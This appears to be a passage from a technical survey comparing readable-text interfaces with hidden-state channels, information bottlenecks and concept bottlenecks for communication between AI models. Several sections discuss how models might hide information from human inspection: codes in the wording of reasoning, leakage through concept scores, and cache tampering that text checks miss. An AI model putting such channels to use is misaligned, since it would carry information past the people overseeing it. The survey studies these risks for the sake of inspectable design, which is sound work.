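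He and colleagues wanted to judge summaries without running the reader, so they estimated the mutual information between each document x and its summary z. They take N documents, have the summariser write a summary of each, and calculate how likely each summary would be if the model were summarizing each of the other documents. The estimate is the average of

log p(z | x) − log[(1/N) Σ p(z | x′)],

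where the sum runs over all N documents x′, including the right one. If a summary would be equally likely for every document, the two terms cancel and the estimate is zero. If it is plausible only for its own document, the estimate reaches its maximum, log N. In practice, they usually calculated the probabilities with a separate model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, because the smallest summarisers sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense.

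This estimate shows how well a summary identifies its document, which may have little to do with how well it helps answer the question. A note containing only a patient's name could score close to the maximum and be useless for a question about the patient's medication. The maximum is also low, at 4.3 bits for 20 documents, however much the summaries contain. He and colleagues found that larger models reached it on some sets of documents, where the estimate can no longer distinguish a good summary from a better one.

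They also plotted error against mutual information per token for reader models of four sizes. Error fell roughly exponentially as the information rate rose, and the curves for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter readers were close together. They call these rate-distortion curves, although the curves show the error that particular models achieved, not the lowest possible error. Dividing by the number of tokens favours short summaries, so a short note can have a high rate and still omit the answer. On web pages, mutual information had a strong negative correlation (r = −0.84) with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larger summarisers tend to do better on both, which could produce much of the correlation.

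The advice to enlarge the summariser makes most sense when the summariser does most of the work of answering the question. It is given the question, so a good summary may already contain the answer, and the reader only has to copy it. In a study by He and colleagues, 36% of the summarisers' errors were wrong answers in the summary, 33% were summaries with no answer, and 30% were missing details. The comparison also favours the summariser, because enlarging a very small model usually helps more than enlarging one that already has 70 billion parameters.

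In teams of coding agents, by contrast, the lead agent's ability mattered a great deal, because the lead still had to write a whole program after reading the other agents' reports. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had agents recreate 200 programs that they could run but whose code they couldn't see. A lead agent delegated work to others and combined the results. The workers were GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. Replacing a Luna lead with the stronger Terra raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol, the strongest, raised it by a further 15.4%. Cheap workers were useful for exploring the program and planning, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

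### Giving a team more ways to talk

Samway and colleagues also tested whether extra communication helps. In their normal setup, the lead sends a worker its task and receives a report at the end. They changed only one thing, letting all the agents message each other while working. Teams of Sol or Terra agents did not measurably improve, and teams of Luna agents lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. In the Sol teams that followed detailed guidance, 84% of messages went from workers to the lead, mostly with news that the final reports would contain anyway. This suggests that widening an interface helps little when the messages it already carries are sufficient.

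Communication helped much more in Park, Kontonis and colleagues' *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), which compared it with no communication. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents shared a log and files while playing unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents, and it would have taken 33 independent agents to match them. Most of the gain came from a few games. Teams of five solved one game 65% of the time, although no agent had solved it in 64 separate attempts.

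The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. Park and colleagues estimate that independent agents would need 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five to match its success rate. But with small budgets, the independent agents did better. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, pairs of agents gained nothing from communicating, and they often couldn't tell whether a partial solution was an improvement. In the puzzle games, completing a level shows that an idea works, so the other agents can tell which messages to trust.

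## Text compared with hidden-state channels

Agents that summarize their work for one another have to put it into words. Some researchers instead let language models directly exchange their hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the models calculate with. A hidden-state channel can carry far more information than a text channel, but nobody can read what passes through it. A designer who requires readable text therefore needs to know how much this reduces performance.

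### What a key-value cache contains

Most hidden-state channels pass a key-value cache. Each layer of a model calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it reads. To process a new token, the model compares it with all the earlier keys to find the most relevant tokens, then mixes their values, which hold the content it takes from them. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the software stores them in a cache instead of recalculating them. A second copy of the same model that receives the cache can continue as if it had read the text itself.

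*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache of Qwen3-8B, an open model, at 144 KiB per token. Each of the model's 36 layers stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value, at 2 bytes per number. The cache for a 170-token question is about 25 megabytes, or 200 million bits. An 80-token note about the same question, at 17 bits per token, is at most 1,360 bits, so the cache is roughly 150,000 times larger.

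This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in information. The sender computes the cache from the question, which holds at most 2,900 bits, and by the data processing inequality the cache can't hold more information about the answer than the question does. The cache can still give the receiver the results of computation that the receiver couldn't do itself. Liu (2026) likewise warns in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 methods, that a richer representation doesn't necessarily contain more useful information.

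A cache can, however, hold information beyond the words it covers. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model read some worked examples and then a question, after which the software deleted the cache entries for the examples. With only the question's entries left, the model got 62.3% right, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept their entries. Most of the examples' benefit had therefore passed into the entries for the question.

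### Projecting one model's cache into another

Different models can't use each other's caches directly, because they split text into different tokens and encode it differently. Cache-to-Cache translates between them with a small trained network called a fuser:

1. Both models read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. The software matches their tokens. If the sender splits a word into more pieces than the receiver does, the software uses the piece that covers most of the receiver's token.
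3. It matches their layers from the end, pairing last with last and second-to-last with second-to-last.
4. For each pair of layers, the fuser calculates a correction from both caches. A learned on/off gate determines whether that layer uses it.
5. The receiver writes its answer from the corrected cache.

In symbols, the new cache at layer n is

Rₙ + Fₙ(Rₙ, Sₘ),

where Rₙ is the receiver's own cache, Sₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and Fₙ is the fuser with its gate. Keeping Rₙ is essential. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a translated sender cache, accuracy on four multiple-choice tests fell to 20.7%, no better than guessing.

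Training used 500,000 general examples and changed only the fuser, not the two models. In the text version, the sender wrote an analysis of the question for the receiver to read. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three senders, the fused cache beat text by 5.4, 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points.

| What Qwen3-0.6B had to help it | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0 |
| Training on the same examples, without a second model | 41.5 |
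| A text analysis from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6 |
| A fused cache from a copy of itself | 46.4 |
| A fused cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0 |

Most of the 5.4-point advantage over text doesn't depend on the sender having information the receiver lacks. Fusing the cache of a copy of the receiver, which adds no new information, still beat text from a different model by 3.8 points, and using the different model's cache added only 1.5 points. The fuser was also trained on half a million examples, while the model receiving text had no training in using the sender's analyses. Training it to use them would make the comparison fairer.

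### Swapping in the wrong cache

Another system, LatentMAS, needs no fuser because all its agents are copies of one model. Each agent's whole cache goes in front of the next agent's. Its developers report an average gain of 2.8% over text and attribute it to the "latent thoughts" the agents exchange. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this explanation by replacing the cache just before it reached the receiver with a cache from a different question, a cache of zeros, or random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real values. They also tested the receiver with no cache.

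They used 500 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks and ran most tests five times. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | Right cache | Another question's cache | Zeros | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
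| Qwen3-8B, medical exams | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

Cheng and colleagues found that a cache from a different question worked almost as well as the right one. They set an equivalence margin of 2.8 points beforehand, matching the gain claimed for LatentMAS, and the difference between the caches fell within it in all seven tests on Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The right cache had a detectable advantage in only one test, 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B on school maths. For Mistral-Nemo-12B they found no advantage, but the results were too imprecise to establish equivalence.

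The medical results show how easily a team could misread such a gain. The right cache raised accuracy by 11 points over no cache, but a cache from an unrelated question raised it by 10.6. Formatting explains part of the gain, since the scoring program couldn't read 554 of the 2,500 answers written without a cache, compared with 34 of those written with the right one. On science questions, Qwen3-4B scored over 7 points lower when it received any real cache.

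The cache did affect the receivers, since replacing it with random numbers made nearly all their answers wrong. But they could see the whole question, so they needed little help from the sender. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a task that the receiver can't do alone. The sender reads four pairs of made-up words, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel". The receiver sees one word and has to choose its partner from four options.

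With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. Its accuracy was 24%, about what guessing gives, when the sender had read an irrelevant list. With another question's cache, its accuracy was only 11%, because it gave the answer implied by the wrong list in almost two-thirds of cases. For Qwen3-8B, having the right cache instead of another question's made no measurable difference on ordinary benchmarks, but it made a large difference when the receiver needed the content.

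Cheng and colleagues repeated this test on Cache-to-Cache and on KVComm, which passes the cache of selected layers, here 11 of 36.

| System | Right cache (%) | Another question's cache (%) | The list as text in the receiver's prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 11.1 | 100 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 99.8 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0 | 22.7 | 99.8 |

The last column is a check that the receiver can do the task, and Cheng and colleagues don't treat it as a test of text messages. A real sender would have to know that the list was worth copying. But the column does show that the task doesn't require a hidden-state channel. The test also puts Cache-to-Cache at a disadvantage, because its fuser was trained on pairs of models reading the same text, not on senders with private facts. The pair of models tested also wasn't in the main Cache-to-Cache experiments.

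Hidden states may matter more on problems that are hard for the receiver. Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS on competition maths, where the cache raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. When the cache came from a different problem, 8.3 points of that gain remained, so 6.7 points depended on having the right cache. They used only 60 problems, and the 95% interval for the 6.7-point gain runs from 0.4 to 12.5 points.

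### Caches selected for the receiver

Passing whole caches between agents becomes impractical when the agents read long documents. Rossi and colleagues used questions such as what the highest elevation is in each of the five largest US states. Three agents read different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens each, and a fourth combined their findings. With Qwen3-8B, the three full caches left the fourth agent no room to write an answer.

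The CacheBack method uses the receiver's question to choose what the sender passes on. After the sender has read its pages, the software adds the question and measures how strongly each word of it attends to each position in the pages. The scoring gives extra weight to a position that matters a lot to one part of the question, and the software passes on only the highest-scoring positions. The senders in the text version also knew the question and wrote reports on it.

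| Model | Accuracy with text (%) | Accuracy with CacheBack (%) | Median time with text (seconds) | Median time with CacheBack (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 | 55.3 | 612 | 192 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.7 | 59.3 | 1,537 | 193 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0 | 59.3 | 603 | 201 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 38.7 | 50.0 | 131 | 102 |

These gains fit the audit's positive result, because here the receiver hadn't read the documents. When Rossi and colleagues selected positions using an unrelated question, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 16-fold compression fell from 46% to 23%. The table probably overstates CacheBack's performance somewhat, since it shows each model's results at the most accurate of several compression levels, measured on only 50 questions.

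It is less clear that hidden states caused the improvement. CacheBack sends one vector per selected position instead of the full cache, and Rossi and colleagues note that the software could send an ordinary token number for any position that comes from the documents. This would make the messages 75 times smaller, which is possible only if about 99% of the positions are document tokens. If accuracy held up in that form, the messages would be almost entirely readable quotations. At 4-fold compression the receiver gets around 30,000 positions, far more than a written report contains, so the experiment may mostly show that long excerpts work better than short summaries. Passing the same excerpts as text would settle this.

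### Accuracy and speed

Hidden-state channels have a clearer advantage in speed, because the sender doesn't have to write a message one token at a time. In Fu and colleagues' timing test, the text version took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for the sender to write an 80-token analysis. The cache-fusion version took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to fuse the caches.

The speedup depends heavily on how much the sender would have written. With three senders, Cache-to-Cache was 3.5, 1.5 and 14.4 times as fast as text. The last sender was a base model that often ignored its instructions and wrote far too much, so a length limit on its messages might have removed much of the difference. Rossi and colleagues submitted all 50 questions at once, and their times include waiting for a free processor. A system that handles one question at a time could gain less.

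Sending a cache also takes time. Liu gives the condition under which it pays:

time saved > setup + S/B + alignment + injection,

where S is the size of the cache, B is the speed of the connection, and injection is the work of inserting the cache into the receiver. A full Qwen3-8B cache for 40,000 tokens is 5.9 gigabytes. Between processors in one machine, at 450 gigabytes per second, it arrives in 13 milliseconds. Over Wi-Fi at 300 megabits per second it takes 157 seconds, and three of them take almost eight minutes. Writing all three text reports took Qwen3-8B a median of 73 seconds.

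Liu's survey lists speedups of up to 24 times for one method and 136 times for another, but warns against comparing them. The studies use different models, hardware and text lengths, and time different things. The 136-fold figure, for instance, covers only the time until the first new token when an agent reloads its saved cache instead of rereading its text, so it doesn't measure the effect of replacing written messages between agents.

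### Information hidden in the wording

Text may carry more than its plain meaning. A model could use a numbered list for "yes" and a bulleted list for "no", then rely on that choice later. If models do this, people who read the messages would miss part of what passes between components, and a filter that rewords the messages would lower performance.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025), an Anthropic study, looked for such hidden codes. It took 10,000 correct maths solutions, with their reasoning, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. It then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. On 1,500 maths problems, the two copies were almost equally accurate.

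Roger estimates that hidden codes contributed at most about 7 points of accuracy. The estimate assumes that paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any code, so the code's contribution could be no more than five times the small gap between the two copies. Removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, so most of its benefit must come from content that survives rewording. Training a weaker model to count to 3,000 before answering gave poor results, which suggests that extra tokens without reasoning don't help much.

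The paraphrases may have preserved some patterns, or replaced them with equivalents that the new copy could learn. A more direct test would reword each paragraph while the model is still reasoning. Roger tried this briefly, but asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered accuracy by 7% on its own, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of rewording. The study also tested an early 2025 model reading its own reasoning in one subject, so it doesn't show how much a paraphrasing filter between two agents would reduce their performance.

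### What a readable-text rule costs

The best-supported drawback of making separately trained models communicate in text is that it takes more time. Hidden-state channels also improved accuracy in these experiments, but the gains are not clearly separated from the effects of extra training, longer messages or effects that a wrong cache also produces. The main sign of any loss besides time is the competition maths result, which comes from one small test. Nearly all the evidence is from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, partly because these methods need access to a model's internal states. Nobody has shown whether the strongest models of December 2026 would lose more or less from using text.

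A designer has to weigh any capability lost by sending text instead of hidden states against the ability to inspect the messages. Liu cites evidence that checking only the text sent with a cache can miss tampering with the cache itself. Digital signatures can detect changes made in transit, but they can't show that the sender's original message is harmless.

There is the least evidence on components that learn to communicate during training. LatentMAS, KVComm and CacheBack connect finished models without any training, and Cache-to-Cache trains only the fuser. Models trained together from the start could develop a code with no short translation into words, and restricting them to text might reduce their capability much more. Cheng and colleagues expect the right message to matter most in such systems. Their audit would work on these systems unchanged, but they haven't yet audited one.

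## Trained bottlenecks and modular pipelines

Most of the interfaces described so far connect models that were already trained when the interface was designed. If a team instead trains the sender and receiver to use the interface, the sender can learn which details the receiver needs, and the receiver can learn to interpret a code that nobody specified. This usually lowers the capability cost. It can also change what the messages mean, so an interface with readable labels may carry information that the labels don't describe.

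### A price for each bit

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, turned the information bottleneck into a loss that a neural network can minimize. For each input x, the sender computes the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the message z is a random draw from it. The receiver reads z and gives each possible answer a probability. Training minimizes the average of

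−log q(y | z) + β · D_KL[p(z | x) ‖ r(z)],

where q is the receiver's forecast, p(z | x) is the bell curve for this input, and r is a standard bell curve that stays the same for every input.

The first term is the receiver's log loss. The second measures how far the message departs from one that ignores the input, and its average is at least the information the message holds about the input. If the sender always uses the standard curve, the second term is zero and the message carries no information about the input. Moving the centre of one number's curve from 0 to 2 and shrinking its spread from 1 to 0.1 adds 5.5 bits to the second term.

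Raising the weight β penalizes information more heavily, which narrows the interface. (In Tishby and colleagues' formula, β multiplies the other term, so raising it widens the interface.) Training a new pair of networks at each of many values of β shows how performance changes with the number of bits in the message. On handwritten digits, the error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. At that point the message held less than log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits, too few to tell ten digits apart. The error was lowest at roughly 10 to 100 bits, where it was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network.

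On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Alemi and colleagues trained a bottleneck on features from a finished network that scored 80.4%. With β at 0.01, the messages held about 45 bits and accuracy was 80.12%. With β at zero, they held over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. The narrow interface was 1.25 points more accurate than the wide one and about 0.3 points less accurate than the original network. Narrowing the interface can improve accuracy because the penalty on information makes the sender less likely to pass on accidental details of the training images.

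The narrow network was also harder to attack. Alemi and colleagues altered 30 images to make each network classify them as soccer balls. They always succeeded against the ordinary networks but only 17 times against the narrow one, which still mislabeled the other 13 images.

The 45 bits are an average, but a security limit has to be a maximum. Each message is still a list of 1,024 numbers, and an attacker would look for unusual inputs that make it carry far more than 45 bits.

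### A codebook of sixteen messages

In vector quantization, the sender computes a list of numbers z, the software finds the closest of K entries in a learned codebook, and only that entry's index crosses the interface. This caps the width at log₂ K bits, whatever the networks learn.

Choosing the closest entry makes training awkward, because a small change in z usually leaves the choice unchanged, and the network gets no signal about how to improve. The usual solution is to pass the training signal back as if the choice hadn't happened, and to add the loss

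‖z − sg[m]‖² + b‖sg[z] − m‖².

Here m is the chosen entry, and sg means that training treats what is inside the brackets as fixed. The first term moves the sender's output towards the entry, and the second moves the entry towards the output. The weight b balances the two terms and does not affect the width, which depends only on K.

*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) combines a 16-entry codebook with a penalty like that of Alemi and colleagues. Four agents searched a simulated disaster area on a 20-by-20 grid, each seeing only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. At every step, a small network controlled whether an agent sent a 4-bit message or stayed silent. The paper's headline results are a 181.8% improvement in performance and a 71.4% reduction in bandwidth, measured against different baselines.

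| What the agents sent | Success (%) | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.8 | 0 |
| Everything they saw | 35.2 | 2,800 |
| Everything they saw, with a larger network | 36.1 | – |
| Learned 4-bit messages | 38.8 | 800 |

The 181.8% gain is over agents that couldn't communicate. Measuring the capability cost requires a comparison with agents that shared everything. The narrow interface was 3.6 points ahead of that baseline and 2.7 points ahead of one with an equally large network. The 2.7-point difference has a p-value of 0.048, above the 1% threshold Farooq and Iqbal set. The agents could therefore send far fewer bits without a measurable loss, but the evidence that the narrow interface improved performance is weak.

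Much of the result comes from learning when not to send messages. When Farooq and Iqbal removed the penalties on sending messages, the system sent 2,891 bits and scored 35.2%, the same as sharing everything. Sending too little also hurt performance, with variants that sent about 450 and 200 bits scoring 32.1% and 18.9%. Two variants that sent about 1,200 bits scored 35.2% and 39.1%, so there was no clear benefit to sending more than 800.

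When an agent normally sends nothing, the receiver learns something from whether a message arrives. The published bit count omits this information and counts silent steps as zero. Treating silence as a seventeenth option makes the interface 4.1 bits wide at every step. Farooq and Iqbal tested only this one simulated task.

### Messages made of named concepts

Nobody chooses the meaning of a learned codebook entry, so people who want to read the messages have to work out the meanings afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, people fix the meanings in advance by naming a list of concepts. The sender scores each concept, and the receiver must predict the answer from those scores.

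Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour, and on knee x-rays, with 10 clinical signs such as bone spurs. They trained the two halves in three ways:

- **Independent:** the sender learns to reproduce people's concept labels, and the receiver learns to predict the answer from those same labels. The receiver meets the sender's scores only at test time.
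- **Sequential:** the sender learns first, and the receiver then learns from the sender's actual scores, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both learn together, minimizing the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets the sender bend the concepts to help the receiver.

| Training | Bird species right (%) | Bird concepts wrong (%) | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0 | 3.4 | 0.435 |
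| Sequential | 75.7 | 3.4 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 3.1 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 82.5 | – | 0.441 |

Using the concepts did not worsen x-ray grading. In bird classification, it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points with independent training and by 2.4 points with joint training. The jointly trained concepts were no less accurate than the independently trained ones, so these figures suggest that joint training loses little accuracy.

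### Leakage

The receiver may be using more than the named concepts, because in sequential and joint training it gets unrounded scores. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 for "red wing" both mean yes, but the sender can encode other information in the difference. Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the answer that the concepts themselves don't contain. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gave an early demonstration with just three concepts, only one of which could be true at a time. A receiver using the scores got 95.9% of answers right, compared with 60% for guessing. The paper concludes that the sender had learned little more than a mild transformation of its input.

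If the software stores each score as a 32-bit number, 112 scores take up 3,584 bits. Rounding each score to yes or no reduces that to 112 bits, and naming one of 200 species takes only about 7.6 bits.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that this spare room matters a great deal on the bird photographs. Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give every picture of a species the same labels, so a bird is labelled with its species' usual leg colour even when its legs are out of sight. Each species also has a unique set of labels. A sender can therefore recognize the species by any means, fill in its labels, and score perfectly on the concepts without looking at them.

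Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original concept labels, which describe what one person saw in each picture. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while published concept models get over 70%. A model that uses only the concepts could exceed 37.5%, because the labels contain mistakes and an image can show a concept more precisely than yes or no. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the published models' extra accuracy comes from.

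Two changes to the sender provided part of the answer. When each score had to come from a small patch of the picture, the species accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Adding joint training to this restriction raised it to 55%, but the share of correct concepts fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Because the sender could not easily recognize the whole bird, joint training apparently improved species accuracy at the expense of the concepts.

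Rounding the scores doesn't solve the problem here, because the pattern of yes and no answers is often enough to identify the bird. For a standard jointly trained model, a simple classifier recovered the species 69.0% of the time from unrounded scores and 68.5% from rounded ones.

Some designs also let information bypass the scores. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a long list of numbers, and the displayed score is only a summary of that list. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of a bird image that a concept described. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the displayed score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person checking the scores would have had little sign that anything had changed.

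### What the restriction costs once it holds

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes models trained with a penalty on any part of a concept's score that the concept's label couldn't predict. In the paper's clearest test, models had to identify the shape of an object held by a robot arm, using concepts that carry little information about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was 99.9% accurate, which should have been impossible from the concepts alone. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%.

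The losses were smaller where the concepts suited the task. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds, from 91.1% to 88.7% on animals, and from 73.8% to 70.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. These losses may be underestimates, because most of the information leaking from outside the concept list was still getting through when Almudévar and colleagues measured them. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model's scores resolved 18.5% of the uncertainty about attributes that weren't on the list, and the strongest penalty reduced this only to 17.6%.

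Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't directly hurt performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. That paper tests for leakage by training one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores. If the classifier trained on the scores does better, that is a sign of leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains the whole model with each picture's concept labels swapped for another picture's. The labels then carry no information about the picture, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way.

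A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage as how much more information a model's concept scores contain about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept model scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based model scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and does not depend on its concepts.

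*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely list every concept a task requires, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. With 22 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 extra unnamed numbers alongside the concepts did so 73.3% of the time. The second model was also trained to predict the species after its own concepts had been replaced with the true ones, so correcting its concepts at test time still improved its answers. For each species, it relied on nearly the same concepts as the independent model.

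That is a good argument if the concepts are meant to let an expert correct the model. It doesn't help a designer who wants to limit what the sender can communicate, because 500 free numbers can carry almost anything.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes text classifiers whose predictions pass through a few hundred concepts, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. ChatGPT wrote the concepts for each class, and another model estimated how well each concept matched each text.

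| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa (%) | Concepts (%) | Concepts with corrected training scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, film reviews | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| AG News, four topics | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia, 14 categories | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The correction removes nearly all of the loss, but it relies on knowing each text's true class. During training, it sets a concept's target score to zero unless the concept belongs to that class. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a favourable review that complains about the prices has a target of zero for "overpriced". The score then partly indicates that the review is negative, which makes the text easier for the receiver to classify but makes the label "overpriced" less accurate. The uncorrected losses of 1 to 5 points are probably a better estimate of the performance lost by using named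 concepts, though some of that loss comes from errors in the automatic scoring.

Writing text takes far more information than any list of concepts can hold, so Sun and colleagues' text generator has a second layer of unnamed neurons beside the concepts. They trained that layer to contain nothing about the named concepts, which made the concepts better at steering the output. Setting the right concept produced news on the chosen topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without this training. The unnamed layer can still carry a lot of information from input to output.

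Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* extends the idea to a general language model. The company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the model's internal state is split into about 33,000 concepts chosen in advance, about 100,000 learned during training, and a remainder. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. But that module includes the learned concepts, so the figure doesn't measure how much passes through the concepts people chose. Guide Labs also reports that the model beats LLaMA2-7B on average with less training computation. But LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and measuring how the concepts affect capability would require training the same model without them.

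### Speech and driving pipelines

Many voice assistants and driving systems have long used readable interfaces between separately trained parts. The voice assistants turn speech into a transcript, which a text model then processes. The driving systems turn camera and other sensor data into a list of nearby objects, with their positions and speeds, and a planner uses that list to choose a path.

A transcript drops tone, emphasis, hesitation and the identity of the speaker. It also omits the recognizer's uncertainty. If a caller's "fifteen" sounded almost like "fifty", a plain transcript contains only one of them, with no sign that the text model should check with the caller. Sending the two most likely transcripts would show the uncertainty and keep the text readable. Sequential training also helps, because a text model trained on the recognizer's real output can allow for its typical mistakes.

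Direct speech models skip the transcript, but comparing one with a pipeline doesn't isolate the loss from the transcript, because the two usually also differ in size, training data and reasoning ability. A fairer test would train one model equally on transcripts alone and on transcripts with recordings, then compare its performance on each.

In driving, the object list leaves out whatever its designers didn't foresee, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. If the perception system is trained separately, only to locate objects accurately, it treats a 20-centimetre error on a distant parked van the same as one on a cyclist beside the car. When it is trained together with the planner, it learns which errors matter, so the same list can support better driving.

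Engineers can also let the planner read the perception system's internal numbers while still producing the object list. This avoids most of the capability loss and keeps the list available for testing and crash investigations. But the list no longer limits what information the planner can use, as with the concept embedding model's displayed scores. The car may brake for something that isn't on the list, or ignore something that is. Engineers can test how much the planner depends on the list by deleting an object from it, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the planned path changes.

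### Codes that agents invent for themselves

Language-model agents can also learn a code without changing their weights, by remembering which messages worked. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini do this over 200 rounds. In each round, both saw the same four objects, drawn from a set of eight. The sender knew which was the target and sent a string of two or three meaningless letters. The receiver then guessed the target, and both learned the right answer. Some agents remembered only the last 20 rounds, and others also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words.

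| Possible messages | Runs per setting | Right in the last 50 rounds, with notebook (%) | Without notebook (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 54 | 48 |
| 8 | 8 | 54 | 54 |
| 25 | 3 | 87 | 75 |
| 64 | 3 | 76 | 58 |
| 125 | 1 | 90 | 68 |

Eight messages are enough to give each of the eight objects its own, but the agents averaged only 54% correct with eight messages, compared with 25% for guessing. Runs either did fairly well or got stuck. If a sender used one message for two objects early on, it could fix this only by finding the unused message and getting the receiver to accept its new meaning, which rarely happened. Even with 25 messages available, most senders used six or fewer for the eight objects.

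A designed code needs even fewer bits. Both agents see the same shortlist of four objects, so the sender could give the target's position in alphabetical order, which takes four possible messages, or 2 bits, and is always right. The agents never came close to that accuracy with 4 possible messages, and they needed 25, or 4.6 bits, to reach 87%.

The notebooks didn't always keep the code stable, because senders sometimes gave an old message a new meaning, which made what the receiver had learned useless. A shared record worked better early on. When the software kept a public table of which messages had succeeded, agents with 27 possible messages got 72% right in the first 50 rounds, compared with 55% for those with private notebooks. Most settings had three runs or fewer, all with one small model, so the exact figures are uncertain. A team that knows a good code can write it into both prompts,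 so a test in which agents have to invent their own may greatly overstate the capability lost at a given interface width.

### When to train both sides together

Joint training is safest when ordinary software limits the number of distinct messages the sender can choose from. With a 16-entry codebook, training can change what each entry means but can't add a seventeenth. Joint training reduces the capability loss because the networks learn which distinctions are useful, and an attacker who controls the sender's input can still send at most 4 bits per message.

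That guarantee covers only the amount of information sent. A designer who writes the typed fields in a scheduling assistant knows that the worst message it can send is a bad time slot. If training assigns meanings to the entries instead, nobody knows in advance what each one will make the receiver do, so the team has to test them all.

If the restriction depends on signals meaning what their labels say, joint training works against it, because the task loss rewards any signal that helps the receiver, whether or not it fits its label. Independent training removes this incentive. The receiver trains only on labels provided by people, so it can't learn to use a hidden code in the sender's scores. The sender can still predict labels for features that aren't visible in the input, as the bird models could, so the labels have to describe the individual case. In Koh and colleagues' results, independent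 training did about 4 points worse than joint training on birds, but on x-rays it still did no worse than the ordinary network.

A team that needs joint training can test how well the messages have kept their intended meaning by replacing them with correct ones written by people. If they have kept it, the receiver should make fewer errors. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary concept models sometimes made more errors as people corrected more of their concepts, which suggests that the receiver had been relying on something other than the labels' intended meanings.

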